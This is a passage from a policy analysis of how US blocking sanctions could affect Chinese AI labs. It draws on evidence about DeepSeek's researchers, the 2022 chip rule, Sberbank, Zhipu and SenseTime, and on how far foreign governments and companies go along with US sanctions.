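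Blocking an executive can also disrupt a company that the US has not blocked. In 2014 the US blocked Igor Sechin, the head of the Russian oil company Rosneft, but not Rosneft itself. OFAC later fined ExxonMobil $2 million for signing documents with Sechin, who was acting for Rosneft. A judge threw out the fine in 2019 because OFAC had not given fair notice that it considered this a violation. OFAC now warns Americans in its published guidance not to sign contracts with a blocked executive, even one signing for a company that is not blocked.

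A lab could work around this by having someone else sign. That would not help DeepSeek if the US blocked Liang Wenfeng, its majority owner, because the 50 Percent Rule would block the company too. Sanctions on a leading researcher who owned few shares would do less immediate damage to the lab. They might even make the researcher more likely to stay, since a foreign employer would be reluctant to hire someone whom many banks refused to serve.

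### Where DeepSeek's researchers have worked

The most detailed evidence comes from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the 223 people who wrote five DeepSeek papers released between January 2024 and early 2025. They took each person's past and current institutions from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, and found usable records for 201. Hoover's June 2026 update added two papers.

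| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, only 15 authors (7%) had a US affiliation in 2025. They were not necessarily people DeepSeek would lose after a designation, because some may have been outside collaborators, or interns who had already moved to an American university.

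The study tracks affiliations rather than citizenship, so it doesn't show how many authors are US persons. But 31 of the 49 with American experience had spent just one year in the US, which is rarely long enough to get a green card. Nine had stayed for five years or more. Even if all nine were US persons and still worked for DeepSeek, they would be less than 5% of the authors with known careers. They averaged 4,541 citations each, though, so losing them would matter more than losing nine typical authors.

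Some of the records also look wrong. The authors' supposed American employers include a children's hospital in Boston and a Florida healthcare company. Zegart and Johnston also list Liang among people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although published accounts place his education and career in China. Some entries in the catalogue probably mix up authors with other people of the same name. Such mistakes would tend to exaggerate DeepSeek's American ties.

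DeepSeek is also only one lab, and comparable figures for its rivals are scarce. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and Wu Yonghui, who took over research at ByteDance's main AI group in 2025, had spent about 17 years at Google. Other labs may therefore have more senior people with long American careers than DeepSeek does, but companies seldom publish their staff's nationality or immigration status.

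### The 2022 rule on Americans in Chinese chipmaking

The closest test of what happens when the US tells its citizens to stop helping a Chinese industry came on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued new export controls. The controls required US persons to get a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even if the equipment involved was not American.

Companies reacted within a week. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its US staff on October 12 to stop all work with Chinese customers, and by the next day the Chinese toolmaker Naura had told its American employees to stop research, according to Fortune (2022). American toolmakers withdrew their support staff from nearly all the Chinese chip factories they served, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022).

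Later that month Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave, according to TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. A senior engineer there said some of them had been key to the company's breakthroughs, Fudzilla reported. Nobody has published a reliable count of the departures. Jeong's *What about US export controls* cites a Wall Street Journal count of 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies, but that count covers people the rule might affect, whether or not they left.

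Many companies had gone further than the rule required. On October 28, three weeks after the rule came out, the bureau explained that the rule covered US persons who authorised, delivered or serviced items for advanced chip factories, but not clerical work. Some people had already left by then. A law firm's commentary on JD Supra concluded that the bureau did not mean to target American employees of Chinese chip companies broadly. The current version of the rule, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, also exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries.

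Some Americans stayed in China by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, gave up US citizenship and became a Chinese citizen again, as AMEC disclosed in its 2024 annual report (zhangxinyue, 2025, *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington*). He planned to sell about 7% of his AMEC shares to pay the resulting taxes, according to figures in Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). The timing suggests that the rule influenced his decision, but doesn't prove it.

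YMTC also recovered, and by early 2025 it was selling memory chips with about 270 active layers, close to the best from its foreign rivals. It's hard to tell how much losing American staff had slowed it, because the US cut off much of its equipment supply at about the same time.

### How AI labs differ from chipmakers

Blocking is broader than the 2022 rule. An American accountant could stay at YMTC under that rule, but would have to leave a blocked lab. Later guidance would also have less room to let people return, because the ban on providing services to a blocked party covers almost any job.

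However, an AI lab depends less on Americans than the chip industry does. Chip factories need the toolmakers' engineers on site to install and repair their machines, and many of China's senior chip experts had spent decades at American companies. Yin, for example, worked in Silicon Valley for 20 years before founding AMEC. Large language models are a much newer field, and many of the people who build them in China learned to do so there.

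A lab could still be vulnerable if one of its few American staff knew how to fix a failing training run and had not taught anyone else. But labs already have to cope with people leaving for competitors. Luo Fuli, one of the 31 people who worked on all five papers in the first Hoover study, later joined Xiaomi, and DeepSeek went on to release its V4 model in April 2026.

Staff who wanted to stay could renounce their US citizenship, as Yin did, though perhaps not in time. Renouncing normally involves an appointment at an American consulate and can take months, and some people owe a large tax bill. Green-card holders can give up their status more easily, by filing a form. Both groups would have to stop working for the lab in the meantime unless a licence covered them. A lab that expected to be designated could ask key people to start the process early, but some would prefer to change employers.

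### Would more researchers return to China?

Sanctions could also help Chinese labs by making Chinese-born researchers feel unwelcome in the United States. The Hoover update found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and that the length of their stay in America did not predict whether they returned. But these authors all wrote papers for a Chinese company, so they were much more likely than others to have gone back.

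The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them still were, so most evidently stayed through trade disputes and tighter visa rules.

Pressure on the researchers themselves may have more effect. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it prosecuted several academics over their ties to China. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues estimated that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better-paid jobs in China may explain part of the increase.

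Blocking one lab would threaten these researchers much less than an investigation of their own work would. A Chinese engineer at Google would keep the same job and visa. If the designation persuaded the engineer to return to China, Tencent or another unblocked company would be a safer employer than the blocked lab. The rest of China's AI industry could therefore gain people while the blocked lab found it harder to hire.

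A broader campaign against Chinese AI companies might drive more people out of the United States, which would do some harm to American labs. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, warns that the United States could erode its scientific capacity and sees limited evidence of the investment that might prevent this.

#### China's travel limits

China is now making it harder for its leading AI staff to leave the country. By May 2026 some researchers, founders and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that the limits also covered some spouses and children, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Both reports rely on unnamed sources,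 and the number of people affected is unclear.

A regulation in force since September 15 also lets the government stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on technology exports and may have endangered industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*.

These limits have some advantages for a blocked lab. Its best people would find it harder to take jobs abroad, and those who could rarely travel anyway would mind less about losing access to US visas. Beijing had already advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, partly because it feared Washington might detain executives as bargaining chips, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

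But the same limits could put off a researcher in California who is thinking of moving back, especially one with family in both countries. Labs would then lose some of the practical knowledge that people carry between employers and seldom write down. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, calls this knowledge "the tacit layer" in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), and expects students and mid-career engineers to move less freely than the elite.

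A blocked lab could try to hire such people for an office in Singapore instead. It would need a local bank willing to process their salaries, and its senior researchers in Beijing might need permission to visit them.

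## What has happened to AI developers already under sanctions?

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, has kept building large language models since the United States blocked it in April 2022. Its executives say its models are about six months behind China's and a year behind America's, though test results suggest a wider gap in some skills. The executives blame a shortage of chips, which Russian companies that the US has not blocked also complain about. Two Chinese developers under milder restrictions, Zhipu and SenseTime, have also kept releasing models, and Zhipu has moved closer to the frontier.

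### How the US blocked Sberbank

The US restricted Sberbank in stages. In 2014 it limited the bank's borrowing from Americans. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, it cut the bank off from dollar payments through US banks. On April 6, the U.S. Treasury (2022) fully blocked the bank and named 42 of its subsidiaries, including its technology arm, Sberbank Technologies. Americans had one week, until April 13, to wind down most business with the bank, according to the law firm Willkie (2022). The wind-down period for MiraclePlus was three months.

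Sberbank could bear this better than most AI developers because the Russian state owns most of it, it held about a third of all Russian bank assets in 2022, and it pays for its AI work from its own profits. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, expected AI to earn it about 500 billion roubles (roughly $6 billion) in 2026, according to Независимая газета's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026). Most of that probably comes from savings and extra lending at the bank, not from sales of its models.

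### The GigaChat models

Sberbank was behind OpenAI before 2022. Its largest Russian-language model then had 13 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. Sberbank launched its chatbot, GigaChat, in April 2023 and published ruGPT-3.5, a related 13-billion-parameter model, that July. The developers had trained that model for about 45 days on 512 Nvidia V100 chips and another 20 days on 200 A100s. Nvidia sold both types in Russia before the war, and Sberbank had opened a supercomputer with more than 700 A100s in late 2021. For its first year or two under blocking, the bank could therefore work with chips it already had.

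The next models got mixed reviews. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that GigaChat MAX, the best version at the start of 2025, matched a DeepSeek model's 80% on a mathematics test but could handle only 131,000 tokens in a conversation, against 2 million for Google's older Gemini 1.5. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes a set of models that the developers trained from scratch. In *Import AI 417*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) found the open-weight versions well below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and thought the closed versions' scores suspiciously high. On one coding test, the open model scored 38% and a closed one scored 87%. The closed models were probably larger, which could explain some of that difference.

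Sberbank then started building much bigger models. In November 2025 its developers published a preview of GigaChat 3 with 702 billion parameters (ai-sage's *GigaChat3*, 2025). Version 3.1 followed in March 2026 (immers.cloud's *GigaChat3.1-702B-A36B*). The July 2026 version, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, has only 432 billion parameters but does better on most tests. The table shows some of the results from the developers' description of the model, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*.

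| Test | GigaChat 3.1 | GigaChat 3.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Working in a command line (Terminal-Bench 2) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH 500) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| Russian-language tasks (MERA Text) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| Average of 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, so on this average GigaChat was about seven months behind. However, GigaChat's developers compared their model with the version of V3.2 that answers without reasoning at length first. DeepSeek reported that V3.2 scored about 73% on SWE-bench Verified with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek had also released V4 by the time GigaChat 3.5 came out.

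GigaChat looks further behind the American models on coding. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified in October 2024, 21 months before GigaChat 3.5 scored 42.6%. The two companies ran the test differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a gap of more than a year.

#### Estimates from inside the bank

Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and Chinese models about six months behind American ones (Computerra, 2026). He blamed a lack of computing power, saying that the developers who can run the most experiments in parallel find good methods first. The radio station Govorit Moskva reported that he also feared the gap would persist. Anton Frolov, who runs the bank's generative AI work, gave the same estimates in October and blamed limited access to advanced chips (Vesti,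 2026).

Dmitry Solntsev, the head of Sberbank's Siberian division, was more optimistic, putting GigaChat only a month behind the latest DeepSeek, down from a year at the start, according to Век's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026). The July results don't support this. Gref's figure is closer to them, but he too has an interest in his estimate, because a modest gap that more chips could close strengthens the case for buying chips.

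### Where did Sberbank get its newer chips?

Sberbank trained GigaChat 3.5 in 8-bit arithmetic at every stage. The A100 has no hardware for the 8-bit format it used. Nvidia's H100 has that hardware, but it first shipped in late 2022, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia. Sberbank must therefore have bought or rented newer chips, probably Nvidia's, since it was blocked. Its developers do not name the chips on the model's page.

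Such chips did reach Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers there between April and August. At eight chips per server, that is nearly 8,900 chips. No public evidence shows that Sberbank received any of them.

Sberbank has also looked to China. In December 2024 President Putin instructed the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research, according to Konstantinovsky of the Council on Foreign Relations. Two months later Vedyakhin promised joint projects but did not name a partner (Business Day, 2025). In May 2026, during Putin's visit to China, Gref said he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. Reuters noted that Sberbank would have to compete with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for Huawei's Ascend 950. Four years after its designation, Sberbank was evidently still trying to secure a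 Chinese supply. *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*, by Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, reports Vedyakhin's view that any alternative to Nvidia would struggle because existing language models rely on its CUDA software.

The clearest Chinese contribution so far is published research. GigaChat 3 and its successors use a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek introduced, and *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* refers users to DeepSeek's instructions for running models of that size. Version 3.5 also needs fewer chips because it is smaller. At one byte per parameter, its 432 billion parameters fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s, while the earlier model's 702 billion do not.

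Sberbank is developing its own chip that calculates with light. In June 2026 a prototype could perform more than a billion matrix multiplications per second, according to Xinhua's *Sberbank unveils Russia's first optical computing processor for AI* (2026). By November a prototype could do more than a trillion operations per second (Kommersant, 2026). An H100 does nearly 2,000 times as many in 8-bit arithmetic, so the device is still a research project.

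### American websites that still host GigaChat

The GigaChat models are still on American platforms, despite a designation that should have closed the accounts there. Hugging Face hosts the weights, including five versions of GigaChat 3.5 listed in ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5*. The developers also direct users to proposed changes on GitHub that let vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, run the model.

There are several possible reasons. The Hugging Face account is named ai-sage, so a search for Sberbank would not find it. Clark attributes the models to SaluteDevices, a company the 50 Percent Rule may not cover. OFAC has also licensed some internet services in Russia, and the exemption for informational materials might apply. Or the platforms may simply not have acted. Whatever the reason, a blocked Chinese lab might keep more of its access to developers than one would expect from the law, at least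 until somebody complained.

Few people seem to use that access. The main version of GigaChat 3.5 had about 1,300 downloads in a month. Sberbank now markets its models to governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America that want an AI system trained on local content. Vedyakhin concedes that such a system will at first be "slower and not as smart" as Anthropic's models, Grok or DeepSeek.

### Was blocking the cause?

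Blocking cannot explain most of Sberbank's chip shortage, because the bank could not have bought an H100 from Nvidia even if the Treasury had left it alone. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on advanced chips for every Russian buyer on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Nvidia suspended its sales in Russia in March 2022, a month before the Treasury blocked Sberbank.

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, is the best comparison with Sberbank. The US does not appear to have blocked it, but its head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, also warned in September 2026 that unequal access to computing power would leave Russia behind (BFM, 2026). Yandex had more computing power than Sberbank at the start of the war, and in June 2022 it published a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 800 A100s. By 2025 it was using Alibaba's published Qwen weights as the starting point for YandexGPT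 5 Pro. Yandex therefore also fell behind and relied on Chinese work, even though it had a stronger start and was apparently not blocked.

The war also drove IT specialists out of Russia. The country's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the total, had left. Foreign investors and customers left too. Russia has a much smaller AI industry than China, and it has no factory that can make advanced AI chips.

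The effects of blocking itself are easier to see in services. Sberbank's main banking app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in April 2022, while Yandex's apps stayed. Blocking may also have made Chinese chips harder to buy, because a Chinese seller or its bank risks secondary sanctions for dealing with Sberbank. But competition from Chinese buyers could explain Sberbank's slow progress in getting these chips just as well, and Yandex hasn't announced a large supply of them either.

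### Zhipu on the Entity List

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing lab spun out of Tsinghua University, to the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. The company replied that the listing would make no substantial difference. In its share prospectus a year later, it made much the same claim but warned investors about the risk to its supplies. A company trying to sell shares has reason to play down such a problem, but Zhipu's later models give the claim some support.

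In January 2024, before the US listed it, Zhipu released GLM-4 and said it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then ten months old. After the listing, Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 in February 2026. GLM-5 scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored less than five months earlier. By this rough measure, Zhipu's lag halved after the listing. However, its next large model, GLM-5.5, is late.

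Zhipu lost the right to buy American chips that other Chinese labs could still sometimes buy, such as Nvidia's H20. It could still rent computing power from Chinese clouds, and it has put more effort into using Chinese chips than most of its rivals. It trained an image generator on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said that GLM-5 could run on chips from seven Chinese makers. It is unclear how much of GLM-5's training used Chinese chips.

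Computing power is still scarce. In January 2026 Zhipu cut daily sales of its subscription for programmers to a fifth of their previous level, and in February it raised the price by about 30%. But Moonshot, which is not on the Entity List, also ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers in July. Zhipu's shortage may therefore have been due more to general limits on China's chip supply than to its being on the Entity List.

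The Entity List did not stop investors or customers from dealing with Zhipu. State-backed funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai invested more than 2.5 billion yuan in the company during 2025. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026 and raised about HK$4.3 billion ($560 million). Its revenue grew from 125 million yuan in 2023 to 312 million in 2024 and about 720 million in 2025, though it lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million. The Entity List restricts services so little that Amazon's cloud business added a Zhipu model in February 2026. Under blocking sanctions, Zhipu could have kept its state investors, but it would have lost American customers and probably most of its international banks.

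### SenseTime under two restrictions

SenseTime, a Chinese company known for face recognition, has been on the Entity List since October 2019, and the Treasury has barred Americans from investing in it since December 2021. The investment ban delayed SenseTime's Hong Kong listing by only about two weeks, and the company then offered the same number of shares in the same price range. It has since sold more shares in Hong Kong several times.

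SenseTime expanded its computing power despite being on the Entity List. The company reported having about 27,000 AI chips in early 2023 and 45,000 by the end of that year. The Financial Times, citing employees, reported in 2023 that SenseTime had used middlemen to buy restricted American parts. SenseTime said it complied with the law.

SenseTime's business suffered more than its chip supply did. Its revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, and its language models have not matched its early success in face recognition. The restrictions may have contributed, but Chinese cities were also spending less on surveillance systems, and the industry had turned to language models, where SenseTime had less of a lead.

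### Comparing the three companies

| | Sberbank | Zhipu | SenseTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Blocked in April 2022; export controls on all of Russia | Entity List, January 2025 | Entity List, October 2019; US investment ban, December 2021 |
| Inputs lost | Dollar payments, US services, app stores; Nvidia chips through export controls | Legal purchases of US chips | Legal purchases of US goods; new American investors |
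| Substitutes | Older chips, newer ones of unknown origin, DeepSeek's published methods | Rented computing power, Chinese chips, state funds | Chinese and other non-US investors; reportedly middlemen for parts |
| Position before | Largest model about one-thirteenth the size of GPT-3 | About ten months behind GPT-4 | Among the leaders in face recognition |
| Position after | Six months behind China and a year behind the US, by its own estimate; further behind in coding | About five months behind the US on one coding test (February 2026) | Not among the leading language-model developers |

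Sberbank, which is blocked, is further behind than Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, but this could be solely because Sberbank is in Russia and Zhipu is in China. The comparison therefore does not establish that blocking does more damage. The table also does not show how well each company would have done without sanctions. Zhipu's progress after January 2025 might mean that the Entity List did little harm, or that Zhipu would otherwise have caught up completely.

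A good test of the sanctions' effect would compare each company with a similar one that was not sanctioned. SenseTime has no such match, because the US put China's other large face-recognition companies, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, on the Entity List within about eight months of listing SenseTime. Zhipu's closest matches are Moonshot and MiniMax. All three companies, including Zhipu, have kept releasing competitive models, which suggests the listing did not cripple Zhipu. But labs' release dates vary by several months for ordinary reasons, so a comparison of three companies could easily miss a delay of two or three months.

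The US blocked Sberbank because of the bank's importance to the Russian economy, and it listed Zhipu partly because the lab was good at AI. The strengths that lead the US to sanction a lab may also help the lab keep improving afterward.

Sberbank, Zhipu and SenseTime are all in a different position from the one Moonshot or MiniMax would be in under full blocking. Sberbank has banking profits to spend and a large home market that uses roubles, while Zhipu and SenseTime kept their access to international banks. None of them has had to replace foreign customers, dollar investors and rented American chips all at once.

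## Would other governments and foreign companies go along?

Many foreign companies would drop a blocked lab even if their own governments told them to keep serving it, because they need American banks, chips or customers more than they need the lab. After 2018 the European Union tried to keep its companies trading with Iran, but most of the large ones left anyway. China has more power over its companies than the EU does. In May 2026 it ordered them to ignore US sanctions on five oil refineries, but within days its bank regulator reportedly told the largest banks to stop making new loans to those refineries.

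### A data-centre owner's choice

Suppose a data-centre owner in Malaysia would earn $30 million more over three years by renting chips to a blocked lab than to the next-best tenant. The owner also has dollar loans, American tenants and plans to buy more Nvidia chips. If losing its American business would cost it $1 billion, the lab's contract is worth keeping only while the chance of that loss is below 3%.

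The chance depends largely on secondary sanctions. In the table, the assumed chance is 10% if the lab's entry on the sanctions list carries a warning about them and 0.5% if it doesn't. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Owner | Cost of losing US business | Expected loss without a warning | Expected loss with a warning | Keeps the $30m contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large operator with American tenants and dollar loans | $1bn | $5m | $100m | Only without a warning |
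| Small operator with one dollar loan | $200m | $1m | $20m | Yes, though the warning removes most of the gain |
| Chinese-owned operator with yuan loans and Huawei chips | $20m | $0.1m | $2m | Yes |

Even if the owner wants the contract, its bank may refuse to handle the payments, because the bank has much less to gain. If the lab pays $150 million over three years and the bank earns 0.1% for handling the money, the bank makes $150,000. A bank that would lose $1 billion without its accounts in New York should refuse the business if it sees even a one in 6,000 chance of losing them. Insurers and equipment suppliers face a similar tradeoff.

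A data centre's owner gives up very little by turning the lab away if another tenant wants the chips. But since the November export rule, some owners in South-East Asia have had trouble finding tenants, which makes a blocked lab more attractive to them.

Companies with few American ties do ignore US sanctions. China's independent refineries kept buying Iranian oil partly because most of them depend less on the US financial system than the large state refiners do, according to Fortune (2026). While a refinery can run on Iranian crude, a data centre operator would find it harder to ignore sanctions because it has to stay on good terms with the United States to get Nvidia's next chips.

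### Europe's attempt to save its trade with Iran

In May 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and announced it would restore its sanctions, including secondary ones. The EU still supported the agreement and wanted European companies to stay in Iran. Its main legal tool was the blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that it updated in August 2018 to cover the restored sanctions. EUbusiness explains that the statute forbids EU companies to comply with the US laws it lists unless the European Commission authorises them to. The companies can recover damages from whoever causes them losses under those laws, and foreign court rulings based on the laws have no effect in the EU.

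The companies left Iran anyway. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, estimates that they gave up at least €38 billion in deals, investment and revenue, of which French companies, including Total, Renault and Airbus, accounted for €33 billion. Siemens, Daimler and Maersk also withdrew or refused new contracts. Most of the companies acted by the end of September 2018, before the US restored its oil and banking sanctions in November. According to ECFR's *Meeting the challenge of secondary sanctions*, the threat of sanctions alone was enough, because almost every European business has some direct or indirect exposure to American markets.

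The EU asked its own lending institution, the European Investment Bank, to support trade with Iran, but the bank raises money in US financial markets and did not want to lose access to them. SWIFT also disconnected Iranian banks under American pressure, although US sanctions do not bind it. A bank that served a blocked lab therefore could not be sure of keeping its SWIFT connection if Washington pressed hard enough.

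In January 2019, Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed its first transaction 14 months later, by which time they had narrowed its purpose from general trade, including oil, to humanitarian goods. Erästö (2020), in *European Non-Proliferation Diplomacy in the Shadow of Secondary Sanctions*, still hoped it could be a test case for a more independent European foreign policy. INSTEX completed no further transactions, and its owners closed it in 2023.

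The blocking statute is also hard to enforce, because a company can say it left for commercial reasons. Telekom Deutschland, for example, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that if the evidence suggested the company was obeying US sanctions, the company had to prove otherwise. But the court also told the German judges to weigh the losses the company might suffer in the United States, where its parent group earned about half its revenue.

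China also struggled to maintain its trade with Iran under US sanctions. According to official figures cited by Clingendael, that trade fell by 30–40% between the summers of 2018 and 2019, though China kept buying some Iranian oil, partly through Malaysia. Trade grew again as China's relations with Washington worsened.

Foreign companies faced more US pressure over Iran than they would over most designations. The US threatened anyone who did significant business with large parts of the Iranian economy, while the entries for the MiraclePlus funds carry no such warning. A European supplier could keep serving a lab blocked on the same terms as those funds with much less risk. But Iran was also worth more to European companies than one lab would be, and European governments badly wanted the trade to survive.

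#### The statute and the International Criminal Court

The EU has been reluctant to use its blocking statute even for an institution it strongly supports. Two months after the US blocked the International Criminal Court in October 2026, the Commission still had not extended the statute to those sanctions. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reported that in November Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called doing so a last resort. Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* reported that on December 4 the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, again gave no date.

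One of the temporary US exemptions for dealings with the International Criminal Court (ICC) ends on April 7, 2027. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the Commission to act before then. So does the Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), which warns that European banks, insurers and technology companies could face secondary sanctions for serving the court. The Iranian case suggests that these companies might stop serving the court even if the Commission acted, although its action would give them a legal reason to continue.

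A blocked Chinese lab could expect less help from the EU. The EU's blocking statute covers only the American laws listed in its annex. The 2022 trade-secrets law is not on that list, and the EU would have little reason to add it for a foreign competitor. The EU would have much more reason to protect the French developer Mistral, but Mistral's suppliers and banks would face the same choice that Total did.

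### What other governments control

No government outside the United States and China has enough computing power to replace what a frontier lab might lose. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the two countries account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Other governments matter more for particular inputs.

| Place | What it controls | Policy | Probable response to a designation |
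|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Chipmaking machines, banks, data centres | Blocking statute for listed US laws; the Netherlands licenses exports of advanced machines | Objections in principle, compliance by large companies |
| Britain | Banks, insurance, Arm's chip designs | Kept its own version of the blocking statute; runs its own sanctions | Often coordinates with Washington |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials, data centres | Export controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023 | Companies comply |
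| South Korea | Most of the world's high-bandwidth memory | Its chipmakers depend on US permission to equip their factories in China | Companies and banks comply |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Capital, energy, data centres | Accept US conditions in return for advanced chips | State companies comply; some small traders do not |
| Singapore | Banks, corporate headquarters, data centres | Does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral measures | Large banks comply |
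| Malaysia | Data centres, server assembly | Recognises only UN sanctions; requires permits to export US AI chips | Depends on each owner's US ties |

What companies do can differ from official policy. Japan has no law that forbids its companies to follow US sanctions. Until the November rule, Japanese companies were free to rent chips to Chinese customers, and one cloud company reportedly supplied Tencent with Blackwell chips near Osaka. Britain does have such a law, but its companies are still cautious. In 2022 Arm reportedly decided not to offer Alibaba its most powerful server designs because it expected the US and Britain to refuse licences.

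Avoiding the dollar may not protect a lab from sanctions, as Iran's experience with South Korea's banks suggests. The banks held won worth about $7 billion that Korean refiners had paid for Iranian oil. After the US stopped allowing these purchases in 2019, the banks would not release the money, even when Iran seized a South Korean tanker in 2021. The money moved to Qatar in 2023, after Iran reached a deal with Washington.

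The Gulf states have the most money to offer a lab. Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested in Zhipu in 2024, before the US put Zhipu on the Entity List. But the head of Alat, a Saudi state-backed electronics company, said the same year that Alat would withdraw from China if the US asked. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In late 2025 the US allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, and neither is likely to risk future deliveries for a blocked lab. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also tie their currencies to the dollar, so their banks need steady access to it.

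Malaysia and Singapore leave more of the decision to companies. Malaysia told a visiting US Treasury official in 2024 that it recognised only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. A Malaysian data centre could therefore serve a blocked lab without breaking Malaysian law, though it might lose its lenders and its chip supply. Singaporean officials have said that companies may not use deception to get around US export controls. Prosecutors there charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

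American policy has also given allies a reason to want alternatives to American models. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependent countries should protect themselves partly with open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. A government that relied on Kimi might object more strongly to sanctions on Moonshot, though it could still use the weights it had already downloaded.

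### China's laws against foreign sanctions

China has developed several ways to punish foreign sanctions since 2020. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) and, for the 2025 totals, on WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*.

| Measure | Powers | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Bars foreign companies from trade with China and investment there | 76 companies added in 2025 |
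| Blocking Rules (January 2021) | Forbid anyone in China to carry out a particular foreign measure | US sanctions on five refineries, May 2026 |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) | Freezes assets, bars entry and lets Chinese parties sue those who carry out foreign sanctions | 39 parties listed in 2025, down from 113 in 2024 |
| Order 835 (April 2026) | Forbids help with foreign measures that China considers improper, perhaps outside China too | EU subsidy investigation of the scanner maker Nuctech, May 2026 |
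| Export control list | Restricts sales of goods with military uses | 82 companies added in 2025 |

In 2025 China used these powers mostly against American defence companies that sold little or nothing in China, so the practical effect was small. An exception closer to AI came in October, when China blacklisted TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, and barred people in China from giving it data. Less than a week earlier, the firm had revealed that a leading Chinese chipmaker used advanced foreign components, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update*. In June 2026 China restricted exports to 56 US companies in response to an American list of companies with military links (Press TV's *China sanctions 56 US companies in retaliation for military-linked blacklist* (2026)).

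#### The refinery order

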